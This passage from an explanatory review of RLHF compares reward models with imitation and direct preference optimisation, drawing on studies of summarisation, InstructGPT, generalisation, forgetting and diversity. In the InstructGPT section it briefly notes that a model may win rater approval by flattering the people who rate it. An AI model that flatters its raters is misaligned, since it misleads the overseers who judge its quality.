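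The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that errors stay small on every run. Developers of language models can't guarantee either condition. They usually fit the reward model before training the agent. Wang and colleagues warn that, without good existing data, collecting suitable examples for this can be at least as hard as the original learning problem. Collecting them is probably easier with language models, because even an untuned model can write plausible answers for people to compare.

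Compatibility with existing algorithms is an advantage for a company that already has reinforcement learning software and engineers who know how to use it. But at least one alternative to reward shares this advantage. Najar and Chetouani point out that policy shaping works with a wider range of methods because it doesn't require a value function or even a reward.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

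People can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't produce, as the Hopper backflip and the Bowling agent showed. Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems with inferring a reward from demonstrations. Good demonstrations may be unavailable, and many reward functions may explain the ones people give. The agent also struggles to outperform the demonstrator. And people don't always demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, a driver who brakes late might prefer a self-driving car that brakes early.

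Judgements are also easier to build into a system than corrections. Najar and Chetouani note that evaluative feedback is usually a yes or no, whereas accepting corrections requires the designer to specify which action each signal stands for.

A trainer who only judges has to wait for the agent to find the good behaviour itself. If one of ten actions is correct and the agent tries them in random order, it needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one. A demonstration shows the right action immediately. A language model has far too many possible answers for blind trial and error, so developers usually train it to imitate examples first, and judging replaces only part of the demonstration work.

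Developers can also use judgements without turning them into a reward, as COACH and direct preference optimisation do. The ease of judging helps explain why comparisons became popular, but not why developers used them to fit rewards.

### One scale for many kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* also proposes a way to combine different kinds of evidence about what people want into one reward, by treating each kind as a choice. The designer specifies the options the person chose from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of each choice follows the same formula as for demonstrations, with the reward of the corresponding behaviour in place of Q and c again measuring the person's reliability. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown, and for a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown.

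The same method works even for an off switch. Suppose a household robot is about to cross a rug to finish an errand, and it thinks its owner is equally likely to care or not care about the rug. The errand is worth 2, and crossing the rug reduces that value by 3 if the owner cares. The owner turns the robot off before it reaches the rug. The method treats this as choosing to have the robot stop, which is worth 0, over letting it finish, which is worth −1 if the owner cares about the rug and 2 otherwise.

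With c = 1, an owner who cares turns the robot off with probability 0.73, and an owner who doesn't care does so with probability 0.12. The robot can therefore raise its estimate that the owner cares from 50 to 86 per cent. Later, the owner chooses a detour that reduces the reward by 1 over crossing the rug. An owner who cares would do this with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't with probability 0.27, so the estimate rises to 95 per cent. Both kinds of feedback change the same estimate of the reward, although they look different.

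Instructions and punishments also fit the scheme, though some kinds of feedback require changes to the original methods. An instruction such as "stay off the rug" can stand for all the routes that obey it. A punishment can mean that the person prefers what they expected the robot to do over what it did. The robot can even learn from the state of a room. If shoes are in a neat row by the door, somebody probably made the effort to line them up.

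The calculation's weakness is that it depends on the right list of options. If the owner turned the robot off because it was bedtime, the calculation would still give 86 per cent, and the robot would have learned something false about the rug. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* acknowledges that this risk arises whenever the designer has to guess the alternatives. In a comparison, the designer knows both options, which may be one reason comparisons are so widely used.

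This flexibility probably did little to make the reward route popular. According to the paper, most work on physical corrections changed the robot's path without changing its reward function. Developers of language models rely mostly on comparisons.

### ChatGPT and shared software

The ideas behind RLHF were available well before it became dominant. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) traces RLHF's theory to "dueling bandits", problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. Researchers had studied these by 2012, and the Atari experiments followed in 2017. The surveys show no sign that the reward route took a clear lead during those years, which suggests that its technical advantages were not enough by themselves.

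The larger change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* reports that attention to RLHF grew particularly after ChatGPT's success, and *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how people take part in training agents, cites ChatGPT as a demonstration that RLHF is effective. ChatGPT did show that the method could work in a very popular product. But it also had a capable underlying model, a free chat interface and training on example answers. OpenAI did not release a version that used the same human judgements in another way, so ChatGPT's popularity can't show that using them as a reward was the best choice.

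Timing also helped. Direct preference optimisation, now the main alternative for training on comparisons, appeared in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT had given the reward route a famous success. The reward route also had a name, "RLHF", that seemed to cover the whole field. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name came into use from 2021 as another term for learning from comparisons, and only later widened to include other kinds of feedback. People who call all learning from human feedback "RLHF" can easily overlook methods that don't use a reward.

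Shared software made the method easier to copy. Open-source libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL include code for fitting a reward model and for training with PPO, so a small team doesn't have to write either from scratch. This probably mattered more in the early years than it does now, because TRL also supports direct preference optimisation and so makes both routes easy to try.

### Who supplies the reward now

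In textbook RLHF, people judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest. Developers have since handed much of the human judging to AI, usually another language model. The AI judge can compare answers to produce training data for a reward model, or score the agent's answers directly. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers.

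Developers can also use AI feedback outside the reward. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) treats people and language models as alternative sources of help for a learning agent. It describes a system where a language model converts a person's instructions into a starting policy, which keeps several cooperating agents from drifting away from what the person wanted. For chatbots, however, developers have mostly kept the reward and changed who or what supplies it.

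For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. GRPO uses the results in the same way as a reward model's scores, so a developer can switch from human preferences to automatic checks without changing the algorithm. This is perhaps the strongest practical reason why rewards have remained central even as developers rely less on human judges.

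People still contribute to automatic checks by choosing the problems and often by writing the solutions or tests. Each time the model writes a group of 16 answers to a problem, one solution is enough to produce all 16 rewards. These rewards are not human feedback in the sense of a judgement about the agent's behaviour, because the person who wrote the solution was not reacting to anything the model did. Anyone who judges by the spread of reinforcement learning in language models will therefore overestimate how much of their training comes from such judgements.

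The remaining human judgements are mostly about qualities a program can't check. Among the six reports, they matter most in CharacterFlywheel and NVIDIA's training for chat, and much less in DeepSeek-V4 and Olmo 3.

Counting new human labels underestimates people's influence, because AI judges learned from human writing and often from earlier human preferences. This indirect influence is harder to control than that of labellers. A developer can ask a labeller why one answer seemed better and change the instructions for the next batch, but may not know that an AI judge picked up a preference from its training, or whose preference it was.

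## Reward-trained models compared with models trained by imitation

Researchers can test whether reward-trained models behave more as people want by comparing them with models that have only imitated example answers. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is simpler and cheaper. Developers normally use it as the first stage of RLHF, so the comparison also shows what the later stages add.

Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of the example answers more likely. If the model gives the next token in the example a probability of p, the loss is −ln p. Suppose the example describes a "large" house and the model divides its probability equally between "large" and "big". The loss is 0.69. If the example puts a meeting on Tuesday and the model divides its probability equally between Tuesday and Wednesday, the loss is also 0.69, although this model would give the wrong day half the time. The loss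 therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a factual error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason to train on human judgements instead. Another is that the model learns to imitate the poor examples too. If a fifth of the examples are careless, a perfect imitator gives careless answers a fifth of the time.

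### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often add a short summary to their posts. The imitation models learned from these summaries, using about 123,000 posts. The feedback models started from the imitation models and then trained with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 65,000 comparisons by paid contractors. Contractors then compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

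Human evaluators preferred summaries from a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters to reference summaries written by people 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an imitation model ten times as large. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70 per cent, partly because it wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its figure to about 65 per cent. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

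Contractors also rated summaries from 1 to 7, giving the top mark to 45 per cent of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20 per cent of the imitation model's and 23 per cent of those by Reddit users. The imitation model was thus nearly as good as its examples, and better examples might have improved it further. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required contractors to spend about as long writing good summaries for the imitation model to learn from as they had spent comparing summaries. They considered this too expensive, since the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. The experiment therefore shows that reward training on careful, paid judgements beats imitation of whatever Reddit users happened to write, but not how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the better data.

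The researchers also had the models summarise news articles without any further training. The larger feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the imitation model of the same size and 5.40 for a model trained on news summaries. But the first three sentences of each article, copied word for word, scored 6.23. These extracts were much longer than the models' summaries, and contractors tended to score longer summaries higher here too. The feedback model's summaries were more than a third longer than the imitation model's, so its lead doesn't come entirely from better summarising.

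### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a wide range of requests. They started from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors, selected by OpenAI with a screening test, wrote example answers, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and judged the finished models.

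The contractors preferred the reward-trained model, InstructGPT, to the largest imitation model 73 per cent of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. But these figures measure approval, which a model may also gain by flattering the people who rate it.

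The reward-trained models also had more training data, and more of it resembled the test prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. The training prompts came from the following sources.

| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts from customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | Example answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings of answers |
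| Training with PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing further |

The imitation model had learned from only 1,430 customer prompts, and many of its other examples were variations on the same instruction. The reward model was trained on rankings for over 18 times as many customer prompts. Training the largest InstructGPT also took about 12 times as much computation as training the largest imitation model. However, the developers used the reward model to choose the best version of the imitation model, so the imitation model also benefited a little from the rankings.

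Ouyang and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-3 to imitate about a million examples each, one from the public collection of language tasks FLAN and the other from a similar collection, T0. These models won only 30 and 27 per cent of comparisons with the imitation model trained on about 13,000 examples, mostly written by contractors, where an equal match would have been 50 per cent. Changing the examples therefore made a difference of 20 to 23 points, about as much as the 23 points that InstructGPT gained over imitation.

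### Unfamiliar requests

People can't judge every request in advance, so a model must also behave as intended on requests unlike those in its training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this with versions of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared imitation, RLHF and best-of-16, which picks the best of 16 answers from the imitation model. The reward models learned from human comparisons, but GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged the results.

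RLHF models did better than models trained by imitation on all the tests, with both familiar and new kinds of data. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news articles as the new data. Models trained to follow instructions were tested on AlpacaEval, a varied public set of requests, and on a harder set in which each request had several steps that often built on one another.

This does not show that RLHF generalises better. If one model's win rate falls from 60 to 45 per cent on unfamiliar requests and another's falls from 40 to 25, the first is better throughout, but both have lost 15 points. Judged by the size of the drop, RLHF and imitation generalised about equally well to news articles and to AlpacaEval. RLHF's performance fell clearly less than imitation's only on the requests with several steps. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's lead over imitation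 also grew by about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval. The evidence that RLHF generalises better therefore comes mostly from one difficult set of instructions, the requests with several steps.

Best-of-16 helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning, because it leaves the imitation model unchanged. It beat both imitation and RLHF in summarizing Reddit posts and news, so choosing among the imitation model's answers was enough to get the whole improvement. In following instructions, RLHF did better than best-of-16. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order changed, and the two tasks differed in several ways.

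### Rewards that a program can check

The controlled studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly use tasks with checkable answers, which need no reward model or human judge, so they are only indirect evidence about human feedback. But they separately test a common argument for reward training, that reinforcement learning teaches general skills while imitation teaches a model to repeat its examples.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples, with reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers tested models on GeneralPoints, an artificial task, and V-IRL, a simulator based on real maps. If a king in a card game counts as 10 during training but 13 in the test, a model that has learned to read the rules and do the sums can adapt, while one that has learned which answers go with which cards will fail. Chu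 and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after imitation made models better at unfamiliar versions of a task like this.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduced this result on three tasks but also tested the imitation model at earlier points in its training. ("OOD", or "out of distribution", means unlike the training data.) Performance on unfamiliar variants of the tasks had risen at first, then fallen as imitation training continued. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost performance but generally didn't surpass the best earlier version of the imitation model. The original comparison had therefore used an imitation model trained past its best point. However, the researchers identified that point from scores on the unfamiliar variants, and a developer who can't foresee those variants may not know when to stop training.

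The choice of training examples mattered at least as much as when training stopped. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the memorising to training on instructions that never vary. When the instructions varied and the examples included worked reasoning, imitation matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that the difficulty of the training examples was another cause. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so its training automatically concentrates on those of medium difficulty, whereas ordinary imitation uses every example. Removing the hardest examples raised a 7-billion-parameter imitation model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by 4.48 points, to 2.62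 points above GRPO. With only the medium examples, the imitation model scored 0.93 points above GRPO.

### Equal amounts of data

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to give both methods the same resources. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, then tested it on 12 sets of other tasks, including science, planning and reasoning in several languages. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Training it to imitate one correct answer per problem worked about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

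That comparison used the same problems for both methods, but the reinforcement learning model learned from eight times as many answers because it wrote eight for each problem. Hou and colleagues enlarged the imitation data in stages. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reinforcement learning run had produced, imitation came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. They then added about 98,000 answers with wrong results, which matched the reinforcement learning run in both the total number of answers and the compute used for training updates. Imitation then did as well as reinforcement learning or better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers helped because many of them contain correct steps.

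They argue that quantity helps because larger collections include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They used another language model to label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often on the new tasks and solved more questions with them.

Imitation did better than reinforcement learning with the best mixture of examples. But 90 per cent of that mixture came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the rest came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The result shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, and even improve on it. But a developer could not have used this mixture to avoid reinforcement learning, because most of the examples had to come from a model trained that way.

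With equal data, then, there is little reason to think that reinforcement learning inherently generalises better. Its remaining advantage is practical, because it needs only problems and a way to score answers, and it produces its own examples at a suitable level of difficulty during training.

For human feedback, the equivalent experiment would hold people's time constant. One group of contractors could spend 1,000 hours writing example answers while another spent 1,000 hours comparing answers. At ten minutes per example and two minutes per comparison, this would produce 6,000 examples or 30,000 comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang, Kirk and their colleagues did not run such a test, so their studies don't show how much of RLHF's advantage would remain if both groups worked the same number of hours. Even if training on comparisons gave better results, the reason might only be that people can judge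 answers faster than they can write them.

### Forgetting

Training a model for one purpose can damage abilities it already had. Ouyang and colleagues found that training with PPO made their models score lower than the original GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. They called this an "alignment tax".

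Strengthening the KL penalty substantially lowered the reward but never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text worked better. It reduced the declines on all the tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while contractors liked the model's answers just as much. The models still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, on a version of SQuAD and on translation. InstructGPT is therefore a poor example of reward training that leaves other abilities intact, although some of the damage may have come from the imitation training its models went through first.

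Later work on reasoning supports the opposite view. *RL's Razor: Why On-Policy Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which Hou and colleagues cite, concludes that models forget less when trained with on-policy reinforcement learning. On-policy training uses answers the model has just written. It mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, so it is less likely to disturb everything else. Imitation can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written.

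The results of Hou and colleagues partly fit this account. With one correct answer per problem, training on examples from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model led to better general reasoning than training on examples from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The difference was largest on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The original model scored 9.2, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7. Imitating the reinforcement-trained version gave 19.4, while imitating Qwen3-14B gave 1.1. That last score is far below what guessing would earn, which suggests that the model often failed to present its answers in the expected form, not that it had lost its knowledge. On another set of reasoning problems, imitating Qwen3-14B raised the score from 10.9 to 42.1. Imitating a distant teacher can thus damage one ability and greatly improve another, and an average over many tests would hide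 both changes.

### Loss of variety

Reward training can make a model's answers less varied, and win rates don't measure this because the judge sees only one answer from each model. Someone who asks for ten story ideas in ten separate requests probably wants ten different ones. Open-ended requests are common. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by purpose, 46 per cent asked for a new piece of text and another 11 per cent for brainstorming.

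Kirk and colleagues measured variety by having each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the imitation model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF, which suggests that the model had come to write in a somewhat uniform style. Best-of-16 did not have this effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it. The finding is limited to short summaries. Early tests on the instruction-following models showed no clear difference, perhaps because the measures don't suit long answers.

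When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, quality fell and the summaries of each post became even less varied, although the penalty should in principle protect variety by holding the model close to the more varied imitation model. Developers may need a different remedy, such as the modified form of RLHF described in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It gave more varied answers than the standard form on a general test of chat models, and GPT-4 also rated its answers higher. So some of the loss comes from how developers usually train against a reward, and they can avoid that part without giving up quality.

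Studies of tasks with checkable answers found a similar contrast. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that imitation increased the number of different ways models continued a solution, while reinforcement learning made them more likely to take the paths they already favoured. The reinforcement-trained model also left more competition problems unsolved after repeated attempts than the imitation-trained model.

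Imitation does not always preserve variety, however. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the model's predictions for the next token from variety in its finished answers, and finds that imitation and reward training affect the two differently. The amount of imitation also matters. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared a model after a moderate amount of imitation with one trained until it reproduced its examples almost perfectly. On a set of mathematics problems, the second model solved slightly more with a single attempt (15.8 per cent against 15.2) but fewer with several attempts (27.0 per cent against 30.5), because its further attempts too often repeated the same mistakes.

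## Using a reward model compared with training directly on preferences

The imitation studies changed both the training method and the type of human data, because the reward-trained models learned from judgements and the imitation models from example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons that would otherwise be used to train a reward model, so researchers can change the training method while keeping the human data the same.

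### How DPO removes the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With its rescaling constant Z written out, the formula is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

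r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ(β ln(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π*(B)/π_ref(B)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a formula that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. The formula contains only probabilities from the language model and its starting version, with no reward term. DPO adjusts the language model until the predictions fit people's choices, using the same loss that would otherwise train a reward model.

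The earlier example with three answers shows that the ideal policy preserves the differences between rewards. The rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and with β = 1 the ideal policy moved the answers' probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, so the gaps between them are exactly right.

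A model trained with DPO therefore still has an implied reward, which anyone can calculate from its probabilities. A developer using a reward model learns the reward first, in a separate model, whereas a developer using DPO learns the reward and policy together.

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, but it gives some pairs more weight than others. A pair gets a weight of 0.95 if the implied reward is 3 higher for the rejected answer, but only 0.05 if it is 3 higher for the preferred answer, since the model has already learned that pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without these weights.

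The first experiments favoured DPO over PPO with a reward model. The models had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained partly on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

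### What the comparisons leave open

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that DPO has a weakness that training with a reward model avoids. Suppose a model can give three answers, and its starting version gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The training data contains one comparison, in which the first answer was preferred to the second. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, so it is as low as possible whenever the second has a probability of zero. A policy that gives the first answer 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. Training with a reward model can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty rules out any answer the starting version never gives.

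The example depends on that exact zero. If the starting model gave the third answer once in a million times, a reward model that mistakenly scored it 20 points above the others would lead the ideal policy to give it almost always (with β = 1). Both methods can go wrong on answers that nobody compared. In practice, training with a reward model has a safeguard, since it generates answers during training and can measure how far they have drifted from the starting model. DPO trains only on the answers in its data. In a small artificial test with eight possible answers per prompt, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare.

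### Why should a detour help?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* how odd it is that training a reward model first often works better than training directly on preferences. All of the reward model's information about what people want comes from the comparisons, so it can lose information but can't add any. Generating new answers and scoring them with that model adds no human judgement either. Swamy and colleagues also proved that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and training is perfect.

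They then looked for the gap in a tightly controlled experiment, training models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts with DPO's loss on both routes. On the direct route, DPO used the human comparisons. On the other, a reward model learned from those comparisons, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. This second procedure is a form of *online DPO*, which means DPO on answers from the current model. It belongs to the reward route here because the reward model supplies the labels.

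Both methods started from the same imitation model and trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. Online DPO still won clearly, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. It also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO on the same human data.

Swamy and colleagues examined the available explanations for the gap. One is that fresh answers are valuable in themselves because they reveal the model's current mistakes. They object that this doesn't explain how the answers help, since the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. Another explanation is that DPO does less to keep the model close to the starting model, a problem Xu and colleagues had raised. This may contribute, but the gap remained even though both routes in the experiment used the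 same restraint.

The results count against two possible explanations for the improvement. The first is that the additional examples make a good policy easier to find, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. If so, more examples should help further, but nearly tripling their number by adding new posts barely changed the win rate. The second is that reward models make better use of varied data. The researchers tested this by collecting a narrow set of comparisons in which every summary came from the imitation model, and applying online DPO after ordinary DPO still brought an improvement.

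The evidence did support one explanation. The separate reward model predicted held-out choices better than DPO's implied reward and picked better summaries in best-of-n selection. But both had started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons, so it was still unclear why they differed.

### Judging is simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that learning to judge text well is simpler than learning to write it well. In a maze, for example, judging a finished path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A few examples may be enough to learn the check, while learning the directions takes examples from all over the maze.

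A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to reflect each token's value, meaning what the token is worth given everything that might follow. DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens, and fitting it amounts to learning these values directly from comparisons of whole answers. With a reward model, the developer learns only the reward, which is simpler, from the human data and leaves the harder part to computation. If training tends to find simple reward functions, the second stage, which trains the policy, only has to search among policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

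Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that the gap should close when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by only about one percentage point. In the other test, they measured quality with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary also occur, in order, in a human-written reference. Judging perfectly by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online DPO did not improve on ordinary DPO in this test.

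The ROUGE-L result may instead reflect a poor reward model, since the model never saw the references for the posts it had to score. A poor reward model would not help under any of the explanations. The two-word test is harder to dismiss, although two words also leave less room for improvement of any kind. Reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well in best-of-n selection as larger ones, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simple. The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, but the experiments showed no sign of that. Swamy and colleagues think they had far too little data to reach that point. They describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems fair.

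### When one of the models is too limited

The proof that both methods produce the same policy assumes that the models can represent the truth. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when they can't, starting with the case where comparisons are unlimited and training is perfect.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a wild mushroom and asks whether it is edible. Answer A advises asking an expert, B confidently identifies the mushroom correctly, and C is equally confident but wrong, which could kill the user. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −5, the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, and β is 1. Under Bradley-Terry, people prefer B to A 73 per cent of the time and C to A 0.7 per cent of the time. A model that has too little information about mushrooms can't distinguish B from C, so it has to treat them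 alike. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer C.

| | Policy can tell B from C | Policy can't tell B from C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can tell B from C | Reward route 0.2%, DPO 0.2% | Reward route 11%, DPO 27% |
| Reward model can't tell B from C | Reward route 27%, DPO 0.2% | Reward route 27%, DPO 27% |

If the reward model and the policy are both expressive enough, training with a reward model and training directly on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO) work equally well. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO works better, because the other method trains the policy on rewards that already miss distinctions present in the preferences.

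A limited policy can only change how often it gives B and C together. The reward model assigns them rewards of 1 and −5, an average of −2, so the second stage makes both rare. DPO has to fit one number to their vote shares, 73 and 0.7 per cent. The average share is 37 per cent, which corresponds to a reward of only −0.54. DPO underestimates how bad C is because vote shares barely change with reward at the extremes. A reward model that can tell the answers apart recovers the full gap between them, so training can balance a likely small gain against a possible large loss.

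Shi and colleagues prove the general versions. When the policy is limited but the reward model is adequate, training with a reward model is never worse than DPO and sometimes strictly better, and online DPO can't always close the gap. When the reward model is limited but the policy is adequate, the order reverses. When neither can represent the truth, the two methods perform equally well if both models have exactly the same limits, and otherwise either can do better. Online DPO can outperform both methods when the limits are the same, but the analysis gives it true preferences for newly generated answers, which a fixed set of human comparisons can't supply.

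Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, matched the predictions. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, using a reward model worked better than online DPO. Online DPO worked better when they limited the reward model by training only its last layers.

It isn't obvious which case is typical of real systems. A policy has a harder task than a reward model because it needs token-by-token values, so at equal size the policy is more likely to fall short. But developers often choose a reward model smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

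Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain an early success of DPO, which they attribute to a weak reward model. In one of the original tests, models had to write positive film reviews, and DPO got more reward than PPO for the same movement away from the starting model. However, DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward, so at least part of its lead must have come from how well PPO optimized the reward.

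### How many comparisons each route needs

Human comparisons are limited in practice, and Shi and colleagues' second result concerns how fast each route learns from them. Suppose a model describes an answer by d features, and people's preferences depend on only k of them. Someone choosing a phone might care about price and battery life and ignore a hundred other details. With n comparisons, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is of the order of

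d/n for DPO, and (k log d)/n for a reward model that exploits the sparsity.

A d of 10,000 is realistic, since Liu and colleagues list feature counts from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. If k is 10, k log d is about 92, using natural logarithms. With 100,000 comparisons, DPO's error is on the order of 0.1 and the reward model's is on the order of 0.0009. DPO would need about 109 times as many comparisons to match the reward model's error, ignoring constant factors that the theory doesn't specify.

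The proof uses a task with two-token answers. The reward for the first token depends on only k of the d features. But DPO also has to learn that token's value, meaning how well the answer is likely to continue after it. This value depends on which continuations the starting model tends to produce and can involve all d features, so it can lack the reward's simple structure.

The factor of 109 is a best case, though. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of the features were relevant. With 10,000 features, k would be 420 to 750, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

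The better rate also requires a method that finds the best set of k features, and there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 from 10,000. For a method that computers can run in practice, the guaranteed error is only the square root of (k log d)/n. The proof that DPO can't beat d/n applies only when n is at least of the order of d², here 100 million. At that size the practical method's guarantee is about 0.001 and DPO's error about 0.0001, so the theorem doesn't establish any advantage for practical methods. The method may do better than its guarantee. When Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 real comparisons, the separate reward model learned people's preferences more accurately than DPO's implied reward as the data became scarcer. That experiment is better evidence for using a separate reward model than the factor of 109.

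### Tests on the same preferences

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of both methods on identical data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used five sets of comparisons, with at most 60,908 pairs from each. Some of the judgements came from people and some from AI models. The table gives average scores over 11 public tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. The starting model scored 56.8.

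| Comparisons | DPO | PPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO, which uses a reward model, scored higher every time than DPO, which trains directly on preferences. The average gap was 0.7 points. Switching DPO from the worst set of comparisons to the best raised its score by 6.3 points, so choosing good data helped far more than using a reward model.

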